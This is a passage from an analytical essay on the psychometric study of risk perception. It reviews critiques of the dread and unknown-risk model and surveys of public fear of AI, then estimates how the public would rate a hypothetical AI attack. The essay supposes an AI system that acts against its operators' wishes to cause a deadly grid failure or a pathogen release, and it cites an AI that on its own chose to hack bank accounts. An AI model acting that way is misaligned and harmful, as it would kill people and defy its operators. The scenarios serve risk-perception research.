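If $E$ is four times as large as $H$, the correlation for one person is 0.2, so dread accounts for 4 percent of the variation in that person's risk ratings. When the ratings of 75 people are averaged, the correlation is 0.95 and dread accounts for 90 percent, because averaging the same answers cancels out the personal deviations. The averages show the shared view accurately but overstate how much of each person's thinking it explains.

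The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg made this his main objection. His *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) reports that the psychometric model explains only about 20 percent of the variance in individuals' raw answers. *Rating the Risks* and the studies that followed it had reported figures several times higher. *A discussion of the limitations of the psychometric and cultural theory approaches* attributes the model's apparent success to "a statistical illusion".

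Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, gave the best reply. They pointed out that the critics had stopped averaging, but most had also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. If two neighbours both think nuclear power is riskier than cycling, dread may explain very well why each of them ranks nuclear power higher, but explain poorly why one rates it at 70 and the other at 50. A model can fail to explain differences between people and still be good at explaining differences between hazards, which is what the psychometric paradigm was for.

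To separate the two changes, researchers need to compare hazards using one person's answers at a time. Willis and colleagues found only a few studies that had done this. In one, from 1988, Kraus and Slovic had 96 people judge the risk of 32 hazards described by seven qualities. Those qualities explained about 94 percent of the variation in the average judgments. When Kraus and Slovic analysed each person separately, the typical figure was 69 percent, with a range of 27 to 98. In studies that compared different people's ratings of the same hazard, the figure was usually between 20 and 30 percent.

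The hazards in the 1988 study were unnamed descriptions, which may have encouraged people to rely on the listed qualities. Willis and colleagues therefore asked 30 people to judge 34 real threats to the environment. Their model again explained individual judgments less well than averages, but the drop was much smaller than critics had often reported. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, then ran a similar analysis in Santiago, Chile, with more traditional hazards and scales. They found that averaging the judgments affected the model's explanatory power about as much as switching from comparing hazards to comparing people.

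So Sjöberg was right that averaging inflates the figures, but his 20 percent underestimates how well the map distinguishes hazards for a typical person. Which figure matters depends on the prediction. Average ratings are useful for comparing hazards, such as predicting whether the public would fear an AI attack more than a plane crash. The nine scales are a much weaker guide to differences between people, such as which voters would demand a ban.

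Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, conclude that most of the links between characteristics and risk also held in individuals' answers in Norwich, though they were weaker. The links for dread, deadliness and harm to future generations were the most dependable. The main exception was again the scale for whether the people exposed know the risk. It was strongly related to the average ratings of injuries and unacceptability, but Marris and colleagues found no relationship among individuals for any of the 13 hazards.

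### Tampering with nature

Sjöberg also argued that the questionnaires had missed an important reason for fear. Some people object to a technology because they think it interferes with natural processes, and none of the nine scales measures that. He tested the idea in *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (Sjöberg, 2000), which reports two studies, one about nuclear waste and one about a possible accident like Chernobyl. "Tampering with nature" predicted perceived risk much better than the traditional dimensions did. When he put them all in the same equation, the traditional dimensions lost most or all of their predictive power.

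The Basel data also suggest that the nine scales leave out something systematic, even with 1,004 risks and average ratings. When Hussain and colleagues added information about which words people associate with each risk, the explained variation rose from 81.8 to 91.0 percent. The improvement seemed to come largely from the emotional tone of the words and how common they are.

Sjöberg's two studies both compared people's ratings of a single hazard, nuclear power. They suggest that people who see nuclear power as unnatural fear it more than other people do. But they don't show that unnaturalness explains why people fear some hazards more than others, or that tampering with nature should therefore replace dread on the map. Unnaturalness seems unlikely to explain the fear of handguns, for example. Even with unnatural and immoral risk included as a factor, the model in these studies explained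 only 28 and 20 percent of the differences between people, according to Willis and colleagues.

A deeper objection is that using dread to explain perceived risk may get cause and effect backwards. In a later review, *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) argues that dread is probably a consequence of perceived risk, because people first decide that something is dangerous and then dread it. Marris and colleagues accept a related point, since they call dread and severity "practically indistinguishable" from risk perception.

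Gregory and Mendelsohn's reanalysis gives some reason to treat dread and perceived risk as separate. People's estimates of annual deaths were among the best predictors of perceived risk, with a standardised coefficient of 0.38. A hazard one standard deviation higher in expected deaths was therefore 0.38 standard deviations higher in perceived risk, with the other qualities held fixed. When the same estimates were used to predict dread, the coefficient was only 0.08, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If dread followed from the belief that something is risky, expected deaths should have raised it too. This does not prove that dread causes perceived risk, because all these studies rely on correlations and both ratings could come from a common source, such as a general bad feeling about the hazard.

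Sjöberg's own alternative predicts perceived risk from a person's attitude to the hazard, general sensitivity to risk and specific fear of the hazard. He reports that it explains well over 30 to 40 percent of the variance, compared with the 20 percent he attributes to the psychometric model. But specific fear is close to dread, so the same question about cause and effect applies to his model.

### Cultural theory

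In 1982, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed a cultural theory that starts instead with people's social lives. It treats fear of particular hazards as an expression of how people think society should work. On this view, a map that gives nuclear power one position for everybody would miss the most important thing, that people disagree about it.

The theory sorts ways of life by two features, which Marris and colleagues explain in their Norwich report. "Group" is how strongly people belong to a bounded community, and "grid" is how far fixed rules and roles govern their lives. The combinations give four outlooks:

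| Outlook | Group | Grid | Expected attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | strong | strong | Trusts official experts and worries about threats to social order, such as crime |
| Egalitarian | strong | weak | Distrusts concentrated power and worries about nuclear power and irreversible harm to the environment |
| Individualist | weak | weak | Worries about limits on people's freedom to bargain and do business |
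| Fatalist | weak | strong | Feels like an outsider with little influence; theorists have made few predictions |

Marris and colleagues tested the theory on the same people who had rated the 13 hazards. The researchers made 25 predictions in advance, and 18 were correct. For example, people with more egalitarian views saw greater risk in nuclear power and the loss of the ozone layer, while those with more hierarchist views saw greater risk in mugging and terrorism. Theorists had expected individualists to fear war because it disrupts trade and contracts, but individualists were less concerned about it than other people.

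The relationships were weak, however. People's outlooks explained at most 12 percent of the differences in how risky they rated a hazard, whereas the nine characteristics explained up to 50 percent. Few people fitted neatly into the four types, as only 14 percent scored above the midpoint for just one outlook. Sjöberg also found that outlooks explained little of the differences in risk ratings, 5 to 10 percent, and concluded that cultural theory had failed.

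Marris and colleagues disagreed because they thought the comparison was unfair. Asking whether people dread a hazard is almost the same as asking whether they think it is risky, so a high correlation is easy to get. The questions about outlook did not mention risk, health, technology or the environment, yet the answers followed the pattern cultural theory predicted. Some cultural theorists reject the test altogether because they think the theory applies to institutions and communities, not individuals.

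This defence is a persuasive case for keeping cultural theory, but not for replacing the map with it. A weak relationship that appears where the theory predicts is worth knowing about, but a forecaster can't learn much from it about any one person. The theory is most useful for understanding blame, which the rating scales leave out. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of the field, explains that Douglas was interested in how people use risk to assign blame, and in why some dangers become political fights while others are tolerated. None of the nine characteristics covers who is responsible for a hazard or whether anyone trusts them to manage it.

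### Which parts of the map to rely on

*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), from the State University of New York at Buffalo, helps to show which scales belong together. It used three surveys of the American public, covering the COVID-19 pandemic, the mpox outbreak, and the vaccines for each disease. For all four subjects, ratings of catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences stayed together on the dread factor, and ratings of how unknown the risk was to the public and to scientists stayed together on the unknown factor. The other scales were less consistent. For two of the four subjects, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

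This is a demanding test, because an analysis of one topic at a time relies on differences between people, where the psychometric model usually performs worst. Dread, deadliness and catastrophic potential also go together on the dread factor in the 2013 data and on the main component of the Basel data. The Norwich data are a partial exception, because dread and deadliness were very closely related but catastrophic potential was grouped with delayed harm and the threat to future generations. With only 13 hazards, though, the Norwich analysis was the least reliable of the set.

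There is therefore good evidence for a dread dimension centered on deadliness, catastrophe and gut-level fear. Control and voluntariness often belong to it, but researchers need to check this for each new hazard. The evidence for unknown risk is weaker. People do distinguish hazards that science and the public understand from those they don't, but the rest of the dimension changes with the list of hazards studied, and a high score on it may go with more fear or less. A forecaster who knew only that a hazard was new and poorly understood could not reliably predict how frightened people would be.

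## How do people rate AI today?

Nobody seems to have studied today's AI systems using the full psychometric procedure, in which people rate AI and a broad list of other hazards on all nine scales. Some researchers have measured only dread and unknown risk for a handful of digital hazards, and others have measured perceived risk and benefit. Pollsters have asked Americans whether they fear AI or expect it to destroy humanity. AI looks fairly ordinary in some of these results and alarming in others, largely because the questions differ.

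### A baseline from before ChatGPT

The Basel Risk Norms come closest to a full set of ratings. People judged "artificial intelligence" and "nuclear energy" on the same nine scales. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting the ratings on 10 October 2022, about seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their article analyses all the rated items together, and the separate ratings for AI and nuclear energy are in the accompanying data file rather than the article.

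The baseline is rough for any single item. Each of the 2,360 people rated 20 of the 1,004 items on nine scales, so only about 47 people rated each item. If their ratings of AI on one scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average has a standard error of $1.5/\sqrt{47} \approx 0.22$. AI and nuclear energy would then have to differ by about 0.6 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The averages are precise enough to distinguish a dreaded item from one that people regard calmly, but they may not show which of two dreaded items people dread more.

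Participants also saw only the name of each item, and Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that items of one or two words are poorly suited to capturing context. In October 2022, one person may have pictured a robot from a film, and another the software that recommends videos. Today most people would probably think of chatbots. If researchers repeated the survey and the ratings changed, they would have trouble telling whether people felt differently about AI or understood the words differently.

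### High on unknown risk, middling on dread

In 2025 researchers in Italy published ratings of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, from 300 employees, about half of whom worked in IT. The employees judged generative AI and six other digital hazards on overall risk and on sets of questions about dread and unknown risk. A high dread score meant that they saw a hazard as severe and hard to control. A high unknown score meant that they found it unfamiliar and uncertain. These are the averages, on scales from 1 to 7:

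| Digital hazard | Overall risk | Dread risk | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Theft of online credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |

Generative AI stands out only on unknown risk, where it scored almost a full point above the next-highest hazard. It ranked fourth of the seven hazards on dread. The researchers place it in the high-dread, high-unknown part of their map, but both scores are only a little above 4, the midpoint of the scale.

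People dreaded generative AI about as much as the theft of their passwords, yet they rated its overall risk far lower (3.94 against 6.34). This may be because the list mixed attacks with tools. Malware, phishing and the two kinds of theft are attacks, while generative AI and internet browsing are tools that people use at work, and these two tools got the lowest risk ratings. Someone rating phishing is already imagining a criminal trying to cheat them. If the list had included an AI system that steals passwords, people might well have rated it like malware. The low rating for generative AI is therefore weak evidence that people would stay calm about an attack by an AI system.

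People who dreaded generative AI more tended to rate it as riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, the highest for any of the seven hazards. Finding it unfamiliar made little difference, as the correlation between its unknown score and its overall risk was −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. This is much like the general studies, where dread predicts perceived risk fairly reliably and unknown risk doesn't.

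Technical knowledge also seems to have helped less with AI than with the other hazards. The researchers sorted the employees into four groups by their answers, and 29 of the 37 people in one group worked in IT. That group felt well informed about most digital dangers and rated none of the six older hazards above 2.93 for unknown risk, but it rated generative AI 4.07. The size of this gap matters more than the exact figures because the groups overlap a good deal.

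### What fear surveys count

Every year Chapman University in California asks a national sample of Americans how afraid they are of a long list of things. In its spring 2026 survey, fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time. According to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026), corrupt government officials ranked first, as usual, followed by another world war and then AI harming the political process. AI hurting the economy ranked seventh.

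Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, pointed out that the fear of AI outranked the fears of a loved one becoming seriously ill or dying. The ranking shows how common each fear is but little about how strong it is, because Chapman ranks fears by the percentage of people who say they are afraid or very afraid. A fear that 60 percent of people have mildly would rank above one that 55 percent feel acutely.

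It also mixes very different kinds of fear. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* (2025), 49.9 percent of people feared a terrorist attack and 49.2 percent feared AI replacing people at work. Losing a job to software is serious, but it doesn't kill people, let alone many at once. If a similar share of people say they fear both, the question is probably measuring something broader than dread. The two AI fears in the 2026 top ten have the same problem, since they concern elections and money.

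It is also unclear how much the fear of AI has grown. The fear of AI replacing people at work ranked 17th in 2025 and was still outside the top ten in 2026. Fear of AI harming politics may have risen sharply, or it may have ranked high because the question combines AI with bad government, which Americans already fear more than anything else on the list.

### Risk weighed against usefulness

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 people who broadly matched the population of Germany to rate short statements about what AI might do or become in the next ten years. The 71 statements ranged from AI carrying out medical diagnoses to AI perceiving humans as a threat. Each person rated a random 15, so each statement received about 230 ratings. Participants judged how likely each statement was to come true, how risky it was for them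 personally, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral.

People rated nearly everything as at least somewhat risky, with an average risk of 34.7. They gave the highest ratings to criminals misusing AI (68.4), AI supervising people's private lives (67.1) and AI determining warfare (66.4). They rated only a few statements as safer than neutral, including AI being humorous (−22.5), AI creating valuable works of art (−11.2) and AI keeping old people company in conversation (−5.9). The average benefit was close to neutral at −5.2, and the average overall value was −19.7.

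Brauner and colleagues then used regression to see how perceived risk and benefit combine in people's overall judgments. If $R$ is the average risk of a statement, $B$ its average benefit and $V$ its overall value, their coefficients give

$$V \approx 1.5 + 0.71\,B - 0.50\,R$$

where the constant follows from the averages above. Ten more points of benefit raise the value by about seven points, and ten more points of risk lower it by about five. Works of art are a good example of what usefulness does. People thought that AI art was fairly safe, but they also thought it useless (−37.6), so the equation gives it a value of about −20, no better than the average statement. A second version of the model, which lets risk and benefit affect each other, gives similar coefficients of 0.67 and −0.49.

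On average, people disliked these prospects more because they seemed risky than because they seemed useless. The average risk was far above zero, while the average benefit was near it. If we put these averages into the equation, risk takes about 17 points off the overall value and benefit takes off about 4. But a point of benefit counts for more than a point of risk, so usefulness does more to explain why people prefer one use of AI to another.

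Risk and benefit together explained 96 percent of the variation in overall value. The figure is this high partly because the ratings were averaged and partly because "useful" and "positive" are close in meaning. Still, the pattern was similar when Brauner and colleagues compared people instead of statements. People who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64) and to judge it more negatively (−0.75). Experts may give risk less weight relative to benefit than the public does. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that risk weighed about half as much as benefit for the public and a third as much for experts.

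The statements that people thought most likely to come true were generally not the ones they thought riskiest. The correlation was only 0.15, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People seem to have judged risk by how bad something would be if it happened.

But the German survey measured perceived risk, and people can rate something as very risky without dreading it. AI supervising private life got almost the same risk rating as AI determining warfare. The scale ran from "low-risk" to "high-risk", so it couldn't distinguish a threat to privacy from a threat to lives.

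### How bad and how likely

To study catastrophic potential, researchers need to ask separately how likely a disaster is and how much damage it would do. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues did this in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) with 18 scenarios in which AI harms whole societies, including economic instability, loss of privacy, terrorists with AI weapons, war between great powers and the collapse of civilisation. The participants were 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts who had recently published at one of the three top machine-learning conferences.

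Voters and experts both thought that existential scenarios, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than the other scenarios but would do much more damage. Their answers resemble those people gave about nuclear power in the 1970s, when they expected few deaths in a normal year and an enormous number in a disastrous one. The comparison is loose, though, because none of the 2024 questions asked for a number of deaths.

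Voters rated both likelihood and damage higher than experts did, and the gap was wider for damage (a coefficient of 0.65, against 0.31 for likelihood). They were especially worried about deliberate misuse, such as terrorist attacks with AI weapons. They also thought existential disasters were more likely than experts did. Only 120 of the roughly 8,000 experts contacted by email took part, and they may not be typical of the rest.

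Voters also linked the dangers more than experts did. Voters who thought misuse was likely tended to think international conflict was likely too, and those who expected conflict also tended to expect catastrophe. Experts mostly judged these probabilities separately. A single shocking event might therefore make voters more worried about several other kinds of AI disaster, including ones that have little to do with it. This is an inference from correlations between answers, since nobody in the survey had lived through such an event.

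People seem to give likelihood a lot of weight when they say what worries them now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. In all three experiments, people were much more concerned about present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, than about human extinction. The catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. According to Huber's report for the university, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come "at the expense of alertness to present problems".

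These findings are compatible with the voters' ratings. Extinction is far worse than a biased hiring program, but it also seems much less likely, and people already hear about biased programs. If that is why extinction worries them less, their calm depends on believing that an AI catastrophe probably won't happen. An attack that killed thousands of people would challenge that belief more than headlines can.

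The belief may already be weaker than it was. Public First, a polling company in London, surveyed 2,064 American adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026, while several heads of AI companies were publicly warning about the technology. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and another 26 percent called it moderate. Altogether, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, including 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of those who had voted for Donald Trump.

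These are very high figures for human extinction, but the answers are hard to interpret. One person may use "moderate" to mean a 2 percent chance and another to mean 30 percent. The question was about what AI might eventually do, so someone could think extinction almost certain and still expect it centuries from now. It also measured belief in a danger, and people who hold that belief may feel dread, resignation or very little.

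Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes a 2023 poll in which people picked threats from a list. About 17 percent picked AI or robots, compared with 55 percent for nuclear war and 38 percent for climate change. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, asked people to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction by 2100 in their own words, only about 7 percent of Americans mentioned AI. Some of the gap between 7 percent and 63 percent probably reflects a real change in opinion since then. But people who wouldn't think of AI unprompted may call its risk moderate when a pollster brings it up, and we can't tell from these polls how many of the 63 percent are like that.

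These surveys are also an uncertain guide to how people would respond to an AI attack, because much of the fear they record is fear of people who use AI. The Germans gave their highest risk rating to misuse by criminals, and the American voters rated misuse as more damaging than the experts did. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. In a destructive AI attack, the system acts against its operators' wishes. Existing ratings don't show whether people would find that less frightening because it seems like science fiction, or more frightening because there is no human attacker to catch.

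### Does familiarity calm people?

If AI is frightening partly because it is new, people should become calmer as they use it. The 2026 Chapman survey gives this idea some support, since people who used AI a lot worried about it less than other people did, according to Marketplace. Using AI may reassure people, but people who aren't worried may also be more willing to use it.

Brauner and colleagues also asked their German participants how well they understood AI and how able they felt to work with it. People with higher scores saw less risk in AI, but the correlation was only −0.18, which means the two shared about 3 percent of their variation. They also saw more benefit, and that correlation was somewhat stronger, at 0.27. Age accounts for some of the link with risk, since older participants had lower scores for AI knowledge and also saw more risk.

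Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of how people perceive the risks of AI built for specific tasks. It found that familiarity and trust were the main influences that reduce perceived risk, and that privacy concerns increase it. A person can become both more familiar with AI and more worried about privacy, for instance by learning how much data a chatbot company stores, so experience could either raise or lower perceived risk.

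Changes over time support the idea less. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes growing concern in a country where AI products have been widely available for almost four years. This is consistent with the finding that heavy users worry less, because worry can rise among users and non-users alike. In an invented example, 30 percent of people use AI regularly, and 40 percent of users and 60 percent of non-users are worried, which makes 54 percent of the public. A few years later, 60 percent use AI, but bad news has raised the worried shares to 50 percent of users and 70 percent of non-users. The total is now 58 percent, even though users still worry less than non-users and there are twice as many users as before.

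Dread in particular may be slow to fade. The 30 hazards in the original questionnaire seemed better known in 2013 than in 1978, but no less dreaded. AI also differs from most of those hazards because it keeps changing. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for years has no experience with an AI system that runs a power grid, and may reasonably see it as new. So daily use could make the word "AI" familiar without making the uses of AI that could kill people much more familiar.

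### Control, choice and the other missing scales

Control is one of the most important qualities on the dread dimension, but few recent studies have measured it for AI. Brauner and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, who surveyed people in Britain about common stories of what AI will bring. Participants felt powerless over the development of AI and thought governments and companies were steering it. That suggests a low sense of control over AI's development, but the psychometric scale measures only personal control over the danger. The Italian researchers included control in their dread questions, but their published averages combine it with severity.

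The control scale would also be hard to apply to "AI" as a single item. People can close a chatbot, but they have no control over the software that manages their electricity supply. Voluntariness has the same problem, because people choose to use a chatbot but rarely choose whether an employer uses AI to sort job applications. An average rating across these uses might fall in the middle of the scale without accurately describing any of them.

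There is even less recent evidence for several other scales. The Basel participants judged whether death from each risk would be immediate or delayed, and whether the risk was chronic or catastrophic, but that was before ChatGPT. The published results of the later surveys include no separate ratings of AI on either scale. The American voters judged how much damage each scenario would do, which is different from whether it would kill many people at once. A slow economic decline can do as much damage as a single night of explosions, but the two would get very different ratings for killing many people at once. Nobody asked people to estimate deaths from AI in a normal year and in a disastrous one, although such estimates explained so much about people's views of nuclear power.

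The results also come from only a few countries. Mengchen Dong and colleagues found, using data from 20 countries, that fears of AI in high-stakes occupations vary systematically between cultures. Brauner and colleagues summarise an earlier survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, which found mostly concern in the United States, Canada and Australia and more excitement in India, Brazil and Nigeria. An average dread rating for Americans may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of the world.

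The Italian dread score for generative AI, 4.39, isn't comparable to the 5.28 that Americans gave nuclear power in 2013, because one combines several questions and the other is a single rating of gut-level dread. A better comparison would need new data, which wouldn't be hard to get. Researchers could add a few specific items to the old list of 30, such as chatbots, AI that controls a power grid and weapons that choose their own targets, and have people rate everything together.

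## Would a destructive AI attack be an extreme dread risk?

Until someone runs a survey like that, the only way to place an attack on the map is to estimate how people would rate it. *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events* (Slovic and Weber, 2002) did this for the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. It put both in the extreme corner of the map, high on dread and unknown risk, although Slovic and Weber knew of no recent study of how people perceived either event.

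This table includes ratings for the hypothetical power-grid attack discussed earlier, which causes several thousand deaths over three days in midwinter. Those ratings are assumptions. The other two columns are averages from the 2013 survey by Fox-Glassman and Weber.

| Scale (what 7 means) | Average of 30 items | Nuclear power | AI attack (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 2.85 | 5.08 | 6.5 |
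| Controllable | 4.32 | 2.19 | 1.5 |
| Catastrophic | 3.19 | 5.97 | 6.5 |
| Dread | 2.84 | 5.28 | 6.5 |
| Certain to be fatal | 4.16 | 5.71 | 6.0 |
| Delayed | 3.59 | 4.39 | 1.5 |
| Not known to those exposed | 2.99 | 3.59 | 6.0 |
| Not known to science | 2.40 | 2.47 | 5.0 |
| Old | 5.33 | 3.73 | 1.5 |

### Reasons for the ratings

The first five scales are the ones that were mainly or partly associated with dread risk in 2013, and most of them suggest that a destructive AI attack would be an extreme dread risk.

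Hardly anyone chooses the software that balances their power grid, and few people know what it is, so the risk would seem almost entirely involuntary. It would also seem uncontrollable, because nobody at home could do anything about the system itself. The rating is 1.5 rather than 1 because a household with a wood stove and a full larder would be safer than its neighbours. The catastrophic rating is the easiest to defend, since this attack kills thousands within three days, and commercial aviation got 6.00, the highest on the list, for crashes that kill at most a few hundred people.

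The fatality rating is harder to set. Participants gave motor vehicles 4.68, even though most car accidents kill nobody, so they seem to have had serious accidents in mind. A rating of 6.0 assumes they would think of an AI attack the same way. Someone who took the question literally might answer 2, because most people in the region would survive the blackout.

The gut-level dread rating is the weakest assumption, because it nearly assumes the answer. The main argument for setting it at 6.5 is that nuclear power scored 5.28 in a country where no reactor accident had killed large numbers of people, whereas a destructive AI attack would already have done so.

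The other four ratings are mixed. An attack of this kind would be new, though decades of films about rogue machines would make it slightly familiar. People would not know which of the systems around them could do the same thing. Engineers could probably reconstruct what the system did but might struggle to explain why, so a 5.0 for "not known to science" seems reasonable. The deaths, however, would be immediate and visible, unlike those from pesticides or radiation.

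Some specialists doubt that a loss of control over AI would look like this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on a possible "warning shot" describes a gradual buildup that then becomes sudden, rather than a dramatic overnight blackout. Even then, the deaths could come quickly, which is what the scale measures. But if investigators found that the system had been preparing unnoticed for months, the danger might seem hidden. On the larger 1987 map, hazards that people cannot observe score higher on unknown risk.

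### A worked comparison with nuclear power

To compare ratings from different scales, we can convert each one to a standard score, its distance from the average in standard deviations, as factor analysis does. The attack's standard score for dread is $(6.5 - 2.84)/0.92 \approx 4.0$. On the control scale a low rating is the frightening one, so the subtraction is reversed, which gives $(4.32 - 1.5)/0.90 \approx 3.1$. These are the results for all five dread scales:

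| Scale | Standard deviation | Nuclear power | AI attack (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 1.00 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.90 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Catastrophic | 1.13 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Dread | 0.92 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Certain to be fatal | 0.94 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| **Average** | | **2.3** | **3.1** |

Nuclear power has the highest average of the 30 items, and commercial aviation is second with 1.5. The most extreme answer on every scale would give 3.8. With the assumed ratings, the attack would score well above all 30 items.

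Unlike a factor score, the average gives five scales equal weight and ignores the other four. Adding the attack to the list with a dread rating of 6.5 would also raise the average dread rating to about 2.96 and the standard deviation to about 1.11, so the attack's standard score for dread would fall from 4.0 to about 3.2.

The result depends on the assumptions together rather than on any single one. Leaving out the dread scale, which comes closest to assuming the answer, gives 2.9 for the attack and 2.2 for nuclear power. Changing the fatality rating from 6 to 2 lowers the attack's score to 2.3, the same as nuclear power's. If all five ratings are one point less alarming, the attack scores 2.1, slightly below nuclear power but still far above aviation. People would therefore have to be much less alarmed than the table assumes to see the attack as an ordinary hazard.

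A similar index for unknown risk would be misleading. Participants thought science understood all 30 items well, with averages between 1.86 for smoking and 3.23 for food colouring, so the standard deviation on that scale is only 0.34. A rating of 5.0 would be 7.6 standard deviations above average and would outweigh the other scales. Immediate deaths would lower the index, at 1.6 standard deviations below average. No item on the list is as new and poorly understood as the attack would be, but the attack's position on the unknown axis would depend mostly on how the researchers combined the scales.

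### Other kinds of attack

An attack could take many forms, and some would get very different ratings. All the ratings in this table are assumptions too.

| Attack | Involuntary | Controllable | Catastrophic | Dread | Certain to be fatal | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid attack with thousands of deaths | 6.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Power cut with few deaths | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
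| Engineered pathogen | 6.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Deadly attack stopped within hours | 6.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Grid attack blamed on the operator | 6.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 2.9 |

**A power cut that kills few people.** If the system wrecks a region's transformers in mild weather, doing enormous damage but killing hardly anyone, the index falls to 1.0, about the same as surgery (0.9) or flying in small private aircraft (1.1). A survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues also suggests that people might see this as an economic disaster. Voters who expected great damage from AI cyberattacks tended to expect great damage from financial meltdowns too, though this link did not stand out among the experts.

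But the death toll may matter less to people's fear than the index implies. *Predicting and modelling public response to a terrorist strike* describes an experiment in which students in San Diego County read about explosions and disease releases at a local theme park. The number of casualties (0, 15 or 495) made little difference to their responses once the researchers had accounted for other features of the event. Their responses depended most on whether the event was terrorism and whether it involved an explosion or a disease.

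Baucum and John (2020), in *The Psychophysics of Terror Attack Casualty Counts*, found something similar over a much wider range of death tolls. They had 684 people read about a biological or radiological attack that killed between 20 and 50,000 people. Ratings of fear and anger did not depend significantly on the number of deaths. Ratings of severity rose logarithmically with it, so going from 20 deaths to 200 raised them about as much as going from 2,000 to 20,000.

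Germs and radiation may be frightening at any death toll, and neither experiment included a power cut. Still, 1.0 is probably too low if people see the power cut as an attack, though it may be about right if they see it as a breakdown.

In the **engineered pathogen** case, an AI system causes the release of a disease that kills many, but not most, of the people who catch it. The index is nearly the same as for the grid attack, because the lower fatality rating offsets the higher ratings for catastrophe and dread. The unknown scales differ much more, because people fall ill days after infection and nobody can see whether they have been exposed. Of the five cases, this one fits best in the extreme corner where Slovic and Weber put the anthrax letters.

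Delay and uncertainty may affect how long fear lasts more than how high it rises. Burns and Slovic (2008), in *The Diffusion of Fear*, simulated a city of a million adults after three events that each killed 500 people: an anthrax attack, a bomb and an accidental propane explosion. Fear peaked at about the same level after the anthrax attack and the bomb. Two months later, 44 percent of the simulated population was still fearful after the anthrax attack, compared with 24 percent after the bomb and 20 percent after the propane explosion. They attributed the gap between the anthrax attack and the bomb largely to the length of the investigation, which they had set at 60 days for anthrax and 30 for the bomb. The percentages therefore follow from their assumptions and are not measurements of fear.

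If engineers stopped the system on the first evening, after several hundred deaths, people might see the attack as somewhat less catastrophic and dread it less. But it would be just as involuntary, and the engineers' quick response wouldn't give people any more personal control. The index would still be 2.7.

Helping people sooner might do more to shorten the fear. In Burns and Slovic's simulation of the anthrax attack, 20 percent of people were fearful two months later when officials and community groups took an average of one day to help and reassure them. With a five-day delay, 62 percent were. However, Burns and Slovic built the assumption that reassurance works into the simulation's equations, and the delay they varied was in helping the frightened community, not in ending the attack.

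**An attack blamed on a human operator.** The public might blame the electricity company even though the system acted against its instructions, for example because managers had ignored warnings. The dread score in the table is one point lower on the assumption that having someone to blame would reduce dread. If it raised dread to 7 instead, the index would be 3.2. The index changes little either way because none of the nine scales measures responsibility, but the public's reaction could be completely different.

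Whom people blame seems to depend on who made the decisions. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. Just over 50 people read each version. When a user had told the system to make money by hacking, participants blamed the user more than the AI (86.7 versus 47.4 on a 100-point scale). When the user had only told it to make money and the AI chose to hack, they blamed the AI more (73.7 versus 49.7). If that pattern holds for a destructive attack, most people would blame the AI more than its operator when it attacked against the operator's wishes.

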